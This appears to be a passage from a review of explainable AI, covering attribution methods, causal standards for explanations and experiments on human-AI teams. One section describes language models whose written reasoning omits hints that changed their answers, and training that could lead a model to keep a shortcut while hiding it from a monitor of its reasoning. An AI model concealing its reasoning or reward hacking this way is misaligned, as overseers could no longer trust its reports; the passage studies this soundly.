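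The proof concerns what explanation methods can guarantee, and they might work better on networks trained on real data than on the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and found the right answers by varying the inputs directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image result is less worrying because the tests concerned single pixels, and people usually look at whole regions of a heat map.

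The theorem leaves several options open. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores reveal the effect of any change. Gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. Most usefully, anyone who can run the model can answer the question by changing the input and looking at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate the chance of detecting a real effect with n random queries as

1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

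where ε is the smallest change in output that matters, δ is the range over which the input varies, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. For an effect of 0.01 over a range of 0.05, with L = 1, five queries give a 92% chance. The number grows exponentially when several inputs vary together, and for ten inputs the researchers put it at roughly 20,000.

A bank could query its model directly for an important decision. Direct queries, and counterfactuals based on them, are clearly better than SHAP for working out what an applicant should change. SHAP's scores correctly divide up the gap between the model's output for one applicant and its average output, but how to divide that gap is a different and less practical question.

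### Language models that explain themselves

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can easily take this text as an explanation of the answer. Unlike a LIME or SHAP explanation, the text can influence the answer, because the model uses it as input when generating what follows. But it may omit other factors that influenced the answer.

Researchers can add a hint to a question to test whether a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer. They ask the same questions with and without the hint, pick out the cases where the hint changed the answer, and count how often the reasoning mentions it. If a hint changes 40 answers and the model mentions it in 10 of those cases, the omission rate is 75%. In a similar 2023 test, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always option A. Models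 then chose A more often on new questions but gave other reasons for the choice. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) cite this work in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* to argue that written reasoning often fails to capture how a model reached its decision.

Further training could make omissions more common. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, a way of scoring well without doing the task as intended. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it, and someone who monitored only the written reasoning could not tell which had happened. A faithfulness score measured on one version of a model may therefore not hold for the next.

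Tests with planted hints show only whether a model's written reasoning mentions the hint. Researchers have no list of everything else that affected the answer, so a low omission rate for hints is weak evidence that the reasoning is complete.

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, argue that explanations can be useful without access to a model's internal workings. They describe a proposal to break a user's question to a chatbot into smaller, related ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the chatbot gets those wrong, the user has reason to doubt the main answer. This tests the answer's reliability without relying on the model's account of itself.

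### Whether explanations have a single standard of correctness

All of these tests raise the question of what a correct explanation would be. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that the true causal model of the system in question is the correct answer to compare explanations with. The paper rejects the common view that the field disagrees because no such answer exists. A causal model lists the relevant variables, gives an equation for how each depends on its causes, and specifies the probabilities of outside influences. With it, one can calculate what would happen after any change.

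Karimi groups the questions people ask into six types, concerning the data, the model and individual decisions. He proves that the true causal model is enough to answer all six completely, and that any other causal model gets at least one of them wrong. Both results follow quickly because he defines a complete and accurate answer as the one the true causal model gives, and assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six. The theorems make his proposal precise but give little independent reason to accept it. He presents the standard as an ideal that people can rarely achieve but can try to approach, like the best possible classifier in statistics.

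The proposal is more convincing for some explanations than for others. The developers of a trained network already have a complete causal model of its behaviour, because they can read every weight and rerun the network with any change. Randomising weights, removing inputs and editing a loan application are all experiments on this system. Faithfulness tests therefore already depend on the standard that Karimi describes, but people still lack a version of the causal model short enough to understand. Karimi similarly regards mechanistic interpretability as successful causal discovery that still needs translating into concepts people can use.

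A causal model of the world is much harder to obtain than a causal model of the predictive model. Karimi lists the obstacles: unmeasured common causes, the need for very large samples, and different causal structures that fit the same data equally well. The pneumonia case shows why the two must be distinguished. A faithful explanation would have shown that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but a doctor also needed to know that asthma did not protect the patients.

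Afroogh and colleagues give another reason that faithfulness is not enough. A model may need an input that has no statistical relation to the outcome. Suppose one sensor measures heat from a machine and the room together, and another measures only the room's heat. A model that predicts breakdowns would subtract the second reading from the first. An explanation that marks room temperature as important is faithful, but an engineer might wrongly conclude that warm rooms cause breakdowns.

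Detailed explanations can be faithful to the model but too complex for users, while simple ones can be understandable but misleading. This is a serious problem when explaining an entire network to a layperson, but it does not apply to every narrow statement. For example, a statement of how much less debt would have secured a loan is short, and the bank can verify it exactly.

Ehsan and Riedl disagree with Karimi that one standard is possible. They say explainability depends on the audience as well as the model, and they want to judge explanations by what people can do with them. In one of their examples, a salesman offers a price recommended by an AI system and loses the client, although the system had shown him the main factors behind its recommendation. It would have helped him more to know that most of his colleagues had rejected the system's prices and that a director had sold at a loss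 because of the pandemic. A test of faithfulness to the pricing model would not reveal that this information was missing.

Karimi partly accepts this, writing that the amount of causal detail people need depends on their goals and that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases. He also discusses the objection that people reason about objects and forces in ways that his kind of causal model represents poorly. A causal model also cannot determine which comparison matters to someone, such as whether a loan applicant wants to know how she differs from the average borrower or what she should change.

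No single standard determines which question to ask about a model's behaviour, but once the question is precise, whether the answer is true does not depend on the audience. An explanation can be useful to its audience and still be false, so its accuracy has to be checked separately. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that paying off a credit card would raise her score. She may find this advice clear and easy to follow, but if she pays off the card and her score stays the same, the explanation was wrong. The bank could have found this out by running the model once on her application with the card paid off.

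## Formal conditions for a person and a machine to do better together

Even if every explanation a bank gave its loan officers were faithful, the officers might lend no better than before, because an explanation can improve a decision only by changing what the officer does with the model's advice. The question is then which ways of accepting and rejecting advice produce synergy, where the officer and the model together do better than either alone. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, were asking related questions decades before machine learning became common.

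### Dividing the work and sharing it

In 1951 a group of psychologists under Paul Fitts wrote a report on the future of air traffic control, which included a list of eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. People appeared to surpass the machines of the day at perceiving patterns, improvising, reasoning inductively and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, doing routine tasks, computing and handling many operations at once. Taken literally, the list implies that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. Human-factors researchers call this division of labour function allocation.

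Critics have objected that people and computers don't have fixed strengths, and that automating one part of a job changes what the person has to do in the rest of it. They would rather ask how the two can work as a team. De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argue that it captures the most important regularity of automation, that designers automate a function when the machine performs it better. They also point out that Fitts's group warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. Perceiving patterns was on the human side of the list, but software now reads X-rays about as well as some doctors. When a person and a machine can both do a task but make different mistakes, giving it to only one of them wastes information the other could add.

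Jean-Michel Hoc and Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine, who study human–machine cooperation, distinguish two abilities that each partner needs. Know-how is the ability to do the task. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to work with the other partner, which includes having a model of what the other can do, noticing when the two are interfering with each other, and making the other's job easier. A highly accurate loan model has know-how. It also has a little know-how-to-cooperate if it warns the loan officer when an application is unlike any it was trained on. So does an officer who has learned which kinds of applicant the model misjudges. *Human-machine cooperation to design Intelligent Manufacturing Systems* applies the distinction to factories that largely run themselves, where operators may not know what is going on when they need to step in. In a first evaluation, an assistance system designed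 around both abilities improved overall performance and acceptability.

### Relying too much or too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three ways people's use of automation goes wrong. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without considering the effect on the people who remain. Disuse often starts with false alarms, which occur because designers forget how rare the event is. Suppose a fraud detector catches 99% of fraudulent loan applications and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If one application in 1,000 is fraudulent, about 98% of the detector's alarms are false, and loan officers will probably learn to ignore them.

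Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course and ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on.

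Trust can fit a system's abilities in several ways. It is well calibrated if it matches how capable the system is, and it has good resolution if it rises and falls with differences in that capability. For example, a loan model might be right about 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones. An officer who trusts it equally with both groups, at its average accuracy, may be well calibrated overall but has poor resolution, and will accept too much of its advice about the self-employed.

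Explanations are a form of what Lee and See call process information, which is information about how a system works. Lee and See expect operators to trust a system more if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem suited to the task. More trust is an improvement only where people trusted the system too little.

Measures of trust are therefore a poor substitute for measures of appropriate reliance, which means following a machine's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, and report that researchers still don't agree on how to measure it. Counting how often people agree with the machine is not enough, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without having judged any of its advice, and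 someone who agrees with it may have reached the same answer alone. Researchers usually record the person's own answer before showing the machine's, so that they can see what the advice changed.

### Eight patterns and two theorems

With both answers and the final decision on record, each case falls into one of eight patterns. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, write each pattern as three digits, for the person's own answer, the machine's answer and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. In pattern 010, for example, the person was wrong, the machine was right, and the final decision was wrong because the person ignored good advice. They then define three conditions:

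- *Human correction* means that Pr(101) is greater than Pr(010). When the final decision follows the person against the machine, it is right more often than wrong.
- *Algorithmic correction* means that Pr(011) is greater than Pr(100). When the final decision follows the machine against the person, it is right more often than wrong.
- *Agreement* means that if the person and the machine give the same answer, the final decision is that answer. Patterns 001 and 110 then never occur.

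Their first theorem states that, under agreement, there is synergy exactly when both kinds of correction hold. The reason is a subtraction. The team is right in patterns 001, 011, 101 and 111, and the machine is right in 010, 011, 110 and 111. Two patterns appear in both lists and cancel out. Doing the same for the person gives

team − machine = (101 − 010) − (110 − 001)

team − person = (011 − 100) − (110 − 001)

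where each pattern stands for its probability. Agreement makes the last bracket zero in both lines, which leaves the two correction conditions. The fourth theorem drops the assumption of agreement and keeps the bracket. There is synergy exactly when both correction margins are larger than 110 − 001, the net loss from overturning answers on which the person and the machine agreed.

The theorems only rearrange counts, so they hold for any data with these eight patterns, regardless of how the person thinks. For the same reason, they cannot predict whether a new team will succeed, but they help locate the failure when a team does badly.

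### Doctors reading X-rays and knee scans

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven clinical studies. In each one, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then made their final decision. Two of the studies had very different results.

| Pattern (person, machine, final) | Spinal X-rays | Knee MRI scans |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 4 | 82 |
| 001 | 10 | 1 |
| 010 | 9 | 238 |
| 011 | 38 | 46 |
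| 100 | 5 | 21 |
| 101 | 45 | 202 |
| 110 | 16 | 11 |
| 111 | 161 | 947 |
| Total decisions | 288 | 1,548 |

In the X-ray study, orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures. The margin for human correction was 45 − 9 = 36, and the margin for algorithmic correction was 38 − 5 = 33. When the doctors and the machine had initially agreed, the doctors overturned 16 right answers and only 10 wrong ones, for a net loss of 6. The team therefore made 30 more correct decisions than the machine alone and 27 more than the doctors alone. Accuracy rose from 0.79 for the doctors and 0.78 for the machine to 0.88 for the team. The study is small, and decisions by the same doctor or about the same image are not independent, so the true gain could be quite different.

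In the knee study, radiologists classified lesions on MRI scans. The condition for algorithmic correction was met, since the radiologists were right 46 times and wrong 21 times when they switched to the machine's answer. But when they kept their own answer against the machine's, they were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so the condition for human correction was not met. They also lost a net 10 correct decisions by changing answers they had shared with the machine. In total, the team made 46 fewer correct decisions than the machine alone. The team's accuracy was 0.77, compared with 0.76 for the radiologists alone and 0.80 for the machine.

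In both studies, the doctor, the machine or both were right in about 95% of cases. A team that always followed whichever was right would therefore have reached about 95% accuracy.

### Why four of the seven studies found no synergy

| Study | Doctor | Machine | Team | Kept own answer: right / wrong | Switched to the machine's: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
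| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Knee MRI scans | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |

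Algorithmic correction held in all seven studies, but only the first three found synergy. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the doctors and human correction did not hold, though in the small-bowel study the shortfall (336 against 350) was small enough that it could be due to chance.

Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a much stronger machine discourages people from correcting it. Their counts better fit the explanation that doctors overruled the machine too often. In the four studies without synergy, doctors kept their own answer in 68% to 87% of disagreements, including most of those where the machine was right and they were wrong. The pattern is also partly arithmetic. The more accurate the machine is relative to the doctor, the larger the share of disagreements in which the machine is right, and the more selective the doctor has to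 be about overruling it.

The design of the studies may also have contributed. The doctors answered before seeing the machine's advice, and a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis may be reluctant to abandon it. Campagner and colleagues recommend this order as one way to prevent people from deferring automatically to the machine, but in these four studies it might have made the main error worse. The X-ray and colorectal studies, which had the largest gains, also used real AI systems, while the other five used simulated ones.

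### Appropriate reliance without synergy, and the reverse

Perfectly appropriate reliance would produce synergy whenever each partner is sometimes right where the other is wrong. Nobody relies perfectly, so Campagner and colleagues use a weaker definition. People rely appropriately if they switch to the machine's answer in most cases where only the machine is right (011 exceeds 010) and keep their own answer in most cases where only they are right (101 exceeds 100). Appropriate reliance in this weaker sense is not equivalent to synergy.

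In the ulcerative colitis study, the doctors and the machine achieved synergy without appropriate reliance. When only the machine was right, the doctors switched to its answer 174 times and kept their own 345 times, so they failed the first half of the definition of appropriate reliance. They still beat the machine, because they kept their own answer in 494 of the cases where only they were right. They also improved slightly on their own first answers, by 70 decisions in 4,336. More than half of that gain came from cases where the doctors changed an answer they had shared with the machine, correcting 52 wrong answers and abandoning 15 right ones.

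Reliance can also be appropriate without producing synergy. Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree about 60 applications, and the model is right about 40 of them. The officer switches to the model's answer in 22 of those 40 and refuses in 18. In the other 20, the officer correctly refuses to switch 15 times and wrongly switches 5 times. This meets both halves of the definition of appropriate reliance. But when the officer overruled the model, the decision was right 15 times and wrong 18 times, so the bank would have done better to use the model alone. Campagner and colleagues list eight extra conditions under which appropriate reliance is supposed to guarantee synergy. This example meets the eighth, so that condition is too weak as they state it. Their first condition does work, because if wrong refusals and wrong switches are equally common, each kind of correct decision outnumbers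 both.

### Why good confidence scores are not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that a team cannot reliably settle its disagreements by following whichever partner is more confident, even if both partners give calibrated probabilities. Calibrated means, for instance, that of all the loans to which the officer assigns a 90% chance of repayment, exactly 90% are repaid. A fixed rule turns the two partners' probabilities into a yes or a no, and the paper calls the rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the *worse* partner, which is a much lower standard than synergy.

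Their theorem is that every reliable rule always follows the same partner, except possibly when another partner is completely certain. (What the rule does when that partner says exactly 50% makes no difference to accuracy.) An invented set of 120 loans shows what can go wrong with any other rule:

| Loans | Officer's estimate of repayment | Model's estimate of repayment | Number repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
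| 90 | 90% | 90% | 90 |
| 10 | 90% | 20% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 90% | 0 |
| 10 | 20% | 20% | 4 |

Both partners are calibrated. The officer estimates a 90% chance of repayment for 100 loans, of which 90 are repaid, and a 20% chance for 20 loans, of which 4 are repaid. The same counts hold for the model. Each alone is right about 106 of the 120 loans, or 88%. When they disagree, the 90% estimate is the more confident one because it is further from 50%, but none of these loans is repaid. Following the more confident partner therefore gives 96 right answers, or 80%, and so does averaging the two estimates.

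The officer's 90% is accurate across all loans that get this estimate, but not for the ones where the model says 20%. To prove the general theorem, Peng and colleagues construct a similar bad case for any rule that sometimes departs from each partner. Complete certainty is the exception, because a calibrated partner who says 100% is always right, whatever the other says. This suggests a modest form of cooperation in which one partner decides and the other overrules only obvious mistakes.

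The theorem shows only that rules of this kind can't guarantee synergy, so Campagner and colleagues overstate the result when they describe synergy as generally impossible under such rules. Averaging may still work well on a particular bank's loans. The theorem also doesn't cover an officer who reads the application and decides case by case, because that officer uses more than two numbers.

Peng and colleagues identify two things that make combining judgements work elsewhere. The first is that the partners err independently. If three jurors do so and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. Nobody can ensure this independence for an officer and a model that look at the same records. The second is learning from past cases how the partners' judgements relate to each other and to the outcome. In the table above, a bank that had recorded past judgements and outcomes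 would notice that loans on which the officer and the model disagree are never repaid. By refusing those loans, it would be right about 116 of the 120, or 97%.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) provides a practical example from a trivia tournament, in which 23 experienced players competed in teams with 16 AI agents built on language models. In one part of the game, the people on a team agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. The teams mostly did better than either the people or the AI alone. But when people and AI disagreed, choosing by the AI's confidence was barely better than chance. The scores were badly calibrated, which made them even less useful than in the theorem.

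The result shows that motivated experts can achieve synergy with AI under favourable conditions. The organisers had the questions written so that people and the AI would make up for each other's weaknesses. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with newer models there would be fewer questions that only the people could answer.

### What an explanation has to change

The counts also show what an explanation must do to help. Take only the cases where the person and the machine disagree on a yes-or-no question, and assume that the team never overturns a shared answer. Let *h* be the number of disagreements in which the person is right and *m* the number in which the machine is right. Let *R* be the fraction of right answers that the person keeps, and *W* the fraction of wrong answers that the person keeps. The team beats the machine if

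hR > mW

and beats the person if

m(1 − W) > h(1 − R)

If *R* and *W* are equal, the first line requires *h* to be larger than *m* and the second requires *m* to be larger than *h*, so they cannot both hold. Someone who keeps right and wrong answers equally often therefore cannot achieve synergy, however much they rely on the machine. An explanation that makes right and wrong advice more persuasive to them by the same amount only moves the team's accuracy from the person's towards the machine's. People can produce synergy only if they tell right advice from wrong well enough to make *R* sufficiently higher than *W*.

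The doctors in the X-ray study and the radiologists in the knee study kept similar shares of their right answers (90% and 91%), but the radiologists kept 84% of their wrong answers, compared with 19% for the doctors. The radiologists were about as good at rejecting bad advice and much worse at accepting good advice. To beat the machine without losing any of their right answers, they would have had to keep fewer than 192 of their 284 wrong answers, but they kept 238. Radiologists in that position need reasons to believe the machine when it is right, and further warnings about its mistakes would help them little.

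An explanation can help people tell right advice from wrong if it gives them something to check against knowledge that the machine lacks. A doctor who sees that a model has lowered its risk estimate for a pneumonia patient because of asthma can overrule it for that patient and follow it for others. A heat map that highlights the same part of a knee whether the diagnosis is right or wrong does not help a radiologist decide whether to accept the diagnosis, even if the map is faithful to the model. Campagner and colleagues suggest that explanations should tell people how reliable the machine is on the case in front of them, or offer alternative diagnoses to consider. They warn that explanations, being persuasive, can otherwise make people defer more to the machine.

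Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped the trivia teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. But players also trusted explanations for superficial reasons, such as the presence of quotations, although coherent reasoning and a correct understanding of the question were better signs that the AI was right. When one of their two AI teammates repeated their wrong answer and correct advice was available, the players failed to take that advice 64.5% of the time.

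To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers therefore have to include cases where the machine is wrong and measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Suppose a loan officer follows the model in 60% of their disagreements, and an explanation raises this to 75%. If the model is right in all the extra cases, the bank gains, but if it is right in only half of them, the gains and losses cancel out.

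## Controlled experiments with people who receive explanations

A complete experiment on the effect of explanations measures performance on the same cases in four conditions. Suppose a bank runs one on old loan applications with known outcomes, and assigns its officers at random to the three conditions that involve people:

| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | 70% |
| Model alone | 80% |
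| Officers with the model's advice | 76% |
| Officers with the advice and an explanation | 77% |

The explanation's effect is the difference between the last two rows, which is 1 point. Officers who saw explanations did 7 points better than officers who worked alone, but the advice by itself accounts for 6 of those points. If the bank had left out the advice-only condition, it might have credited the explanation with all 7. The experiment also showed no synergy, because the model alone was right more often than any group of officers.

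Many researchers invent the machine's advice so that they can control how often and in what way it is wrong. To compare experiments that use different tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores. For example, if an explanation changes the average score by 1 point and participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the effect is 0.1. Cohen's *d* and Hedges' *g* are two versions of this measure. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

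### Predicting a model and correcting it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether being able to read an interpretable model directly helps people use its predictions. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the selling prices of apartments with the help of a linear model.

Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and the same predictions. The researchers varied only whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its weights. Participants who were shown the two-input model's weights could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. All participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

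In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, those who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in it, by 0.25 on a five-point scale. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other participants followed an eight-input black box. Following it would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

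The last two apartments in the experiment were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it did not account for the ratio of bedrooms to bathrooms. Participants who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this prediction than those who had a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights made the worst price estimates of any group that had a model.

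The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself, and two further experiments support this. In the third, participants estimated every price before encountering the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its errors. In the fourth, some participants read a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The researchers found no significant difference between the clear model and the black box among these participants, but the difference reappeared among those who got no warning.

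A loan officer who can recompute a score by hand may therefore still miss that the model is wrong about an applicant. Readable weights can be more useful to developers, who have time to study them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed the large weight on bathrooms and used it to design the apartments for which the model would make bad predictions.

### More agreement with right and wrong advice

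In most early experiments, the machine was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people agree with it more often improved their results. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, removed this advantage by choosing cases on which people and AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: classifying beer reviews as positive or negative, classifying book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test.

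One group worked alone. A second saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME identified the words that had most influenced the AI, and the interface highlighted them. Some participants saw only the evidence for the AI's answer, while others also saw the evidence against it. For the logic questions, the researchers wrote short arguments themselves because they found no automatic method that worked.

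On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence score reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. In all three tasks, people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone, but no kind of explanation significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence score.

The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. In terms of the formal conditions for synergy, the explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice but not much better at telling whether it was right.

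The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, participants who saw an explanation of its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people working alone had judged these reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were probably easy to see. Participants also found out after every review whether they had been right, and Bansal and colleagues think they may have learned from this to rely on the AI less.

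The explanations may also have provided little extra help because participants could already use the confidence scores to see where to be careful. Each review task had 50 reviews, and the AI was wrong about eight of them. Seven of these mistakes were among the 25 reviews on which it was least confident, so its error rate was 28% in that half and 4% in the other.

Bansal and colleagues tried to build on this with an adaptive explanation, which presented evidence for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in the doubtful cases, as intended. However, their final accuracy did not improve significantly, and those who rejected a wrong answer still had to find the right one.

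### Making people think first

People may ignore the content of explanations because checking each one takes effort. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. They tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt this habit. Participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

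The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and picked a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. For the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Its explanation included a list of the ingredients it had recognised, so a careful participant could notice, for instance, that the list omitted the rice on the plate.

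| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct choices, an effect of 0.66. Participants with no AI still did much better on these meals. Over all meals, the designs did not improve accuracy, apparently because they made people reject more good advice as well as more bad advice. If the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, the overall figures imply that accuracy on those meals was roughly 72% with immediate explanations and 67% with cognitive forcing.

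Every participant who received the AI's suggestion could also see an explanation, so the experiment cannot establish whether the explanations themselves did harm. It does show that the same explanation can have different effects depending on when and how people see it.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Participants who trusted the AI more, or liked working with it more, did worse when it was wrong. A company that chose an interface by user ratings might therefore pick the one that makes people most likely to accept the AI's answers uncritically. When participants were scored on the complete answer, including the best replacement, the forcing designs significantly improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes only among those who said they enjoy demanding mental work.

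Accepting wrong advice can even be rational if checking it costs enough effort. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) show that someone who wants to maximise their own payoff should accept the AI's advice when

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ / (γ + β)

Here γ is the reward for a correct decision, β the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the cost of the effort of working out the answer. If a correct answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one has no penalty, and the effort costs the equivalent of 1 penny, a person who would be right 90% of the time can expect 5.4 − 1 = 4.4 pence from working it out. Accepting advice that is right 75% of the time brings an expected 4.5 pence, so accepting is better for the person but worse for whoever needs the right answer.

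Holstein and colleagues tested different payment schemes on 180 people who classified distorted photographs with an AI's help. One group could earn a bonus for correctly solving a case on their own, but only when the AI's confidence was low. These participants accepted wrong advice less often and performed better. When the bonus was available for every case, people pursued it at the expense of accuracy.

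These participants saw confidence levels but no explanations, yet the result matters for experiments on explanations because reading an explanation also takes effort. In *Incentive-Tuning*, Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed 97 papers on how paid online workers make decisions with AI. Of the 88 that described the payment, 41 mentioned a base payment and no bonus. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, paid a flat fee. But low stakes cannot account for all the disappointing results, because Bansal and colleagues paid for every correct answer and offered extra money for beating the AI.

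### Heat maps in medicine and manufacturing

Professionals have knowledge that online workers lack, so they might use explanations better. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were to be causes.

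Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI, three with advice from an ordinary model, and three with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density, which indicate a patient's age but are irrelevant to pneumonia.

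| Change from unassisted accuracy (73.0%) | Advice only | Advice with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw heat maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The heat maps may have reduced accuracy slightly, or they may have prevented much of the loss caused by the biased model. Even a 7.2-point benefit would have left clinicians about 4 points below their unassisted accuracy.

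This result casts doubt on the idea that clinicians can act as a safeguard by inspecting a model's explanations. The maps did contain a warning sign, since they highlighted bones when the question was about lungs. But a clinician had to notice this, work out that the model was estimating age, and discard its advice. A sentence saying that the prediction depended mainly on the patient's age might have worked better, but Jabbour and colleagues tested only images.

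An experiment with neurosurgeons also found little benefit from heat maps. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a SmoothGrad heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, although the map came last and any practice gained during the experiment would have favoured it.

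Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They found that heat maps improved the performance of factory inspectors looking for faults in products and radiologists looking for signs of disease in images. They had expected the maps to help because experts could compare a prediction with their own knowledge.

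The type of task may account for the different results. An inspector who sees a highlighted spot on a product can check that spot for a fault, so the map makes good advice easier to confirm and bad advice easier to reject. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians had to weigh the X-ray together with symptoms and laboratory results, and looking at the highlighted area could not settle the diagnosis. No experiment described here varied the type of task while keeping the explanation the same, so this remains a plausible guess.

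### Explanations written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in ordinary sentences, so people don't have to interpret a heat map. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, tested this with 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective, which depends partly on whether it credits effort instead of ability. Each participant made 20 judgements in each of five conditions. GPT-4 answered correctly for 16 of the 20.

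| Condition | Tutors correct | Others correct | Seconds per judgement (tutors / others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% | 71.4% | 6.7 / 7.2 |
| Answer only | 70.3% | 74.2% | 5.9 / 6.9 |
| Answer and written reasons | 72.6% | 74.8% | 10.3 / 11.9 |
| Answer and highlighted phrases | 70.7% | 76.2% | 11.1 / 12.6 |
| Answer, reasons and highlights | 72.9% | 76.8% | 11.9 / 12.1 |

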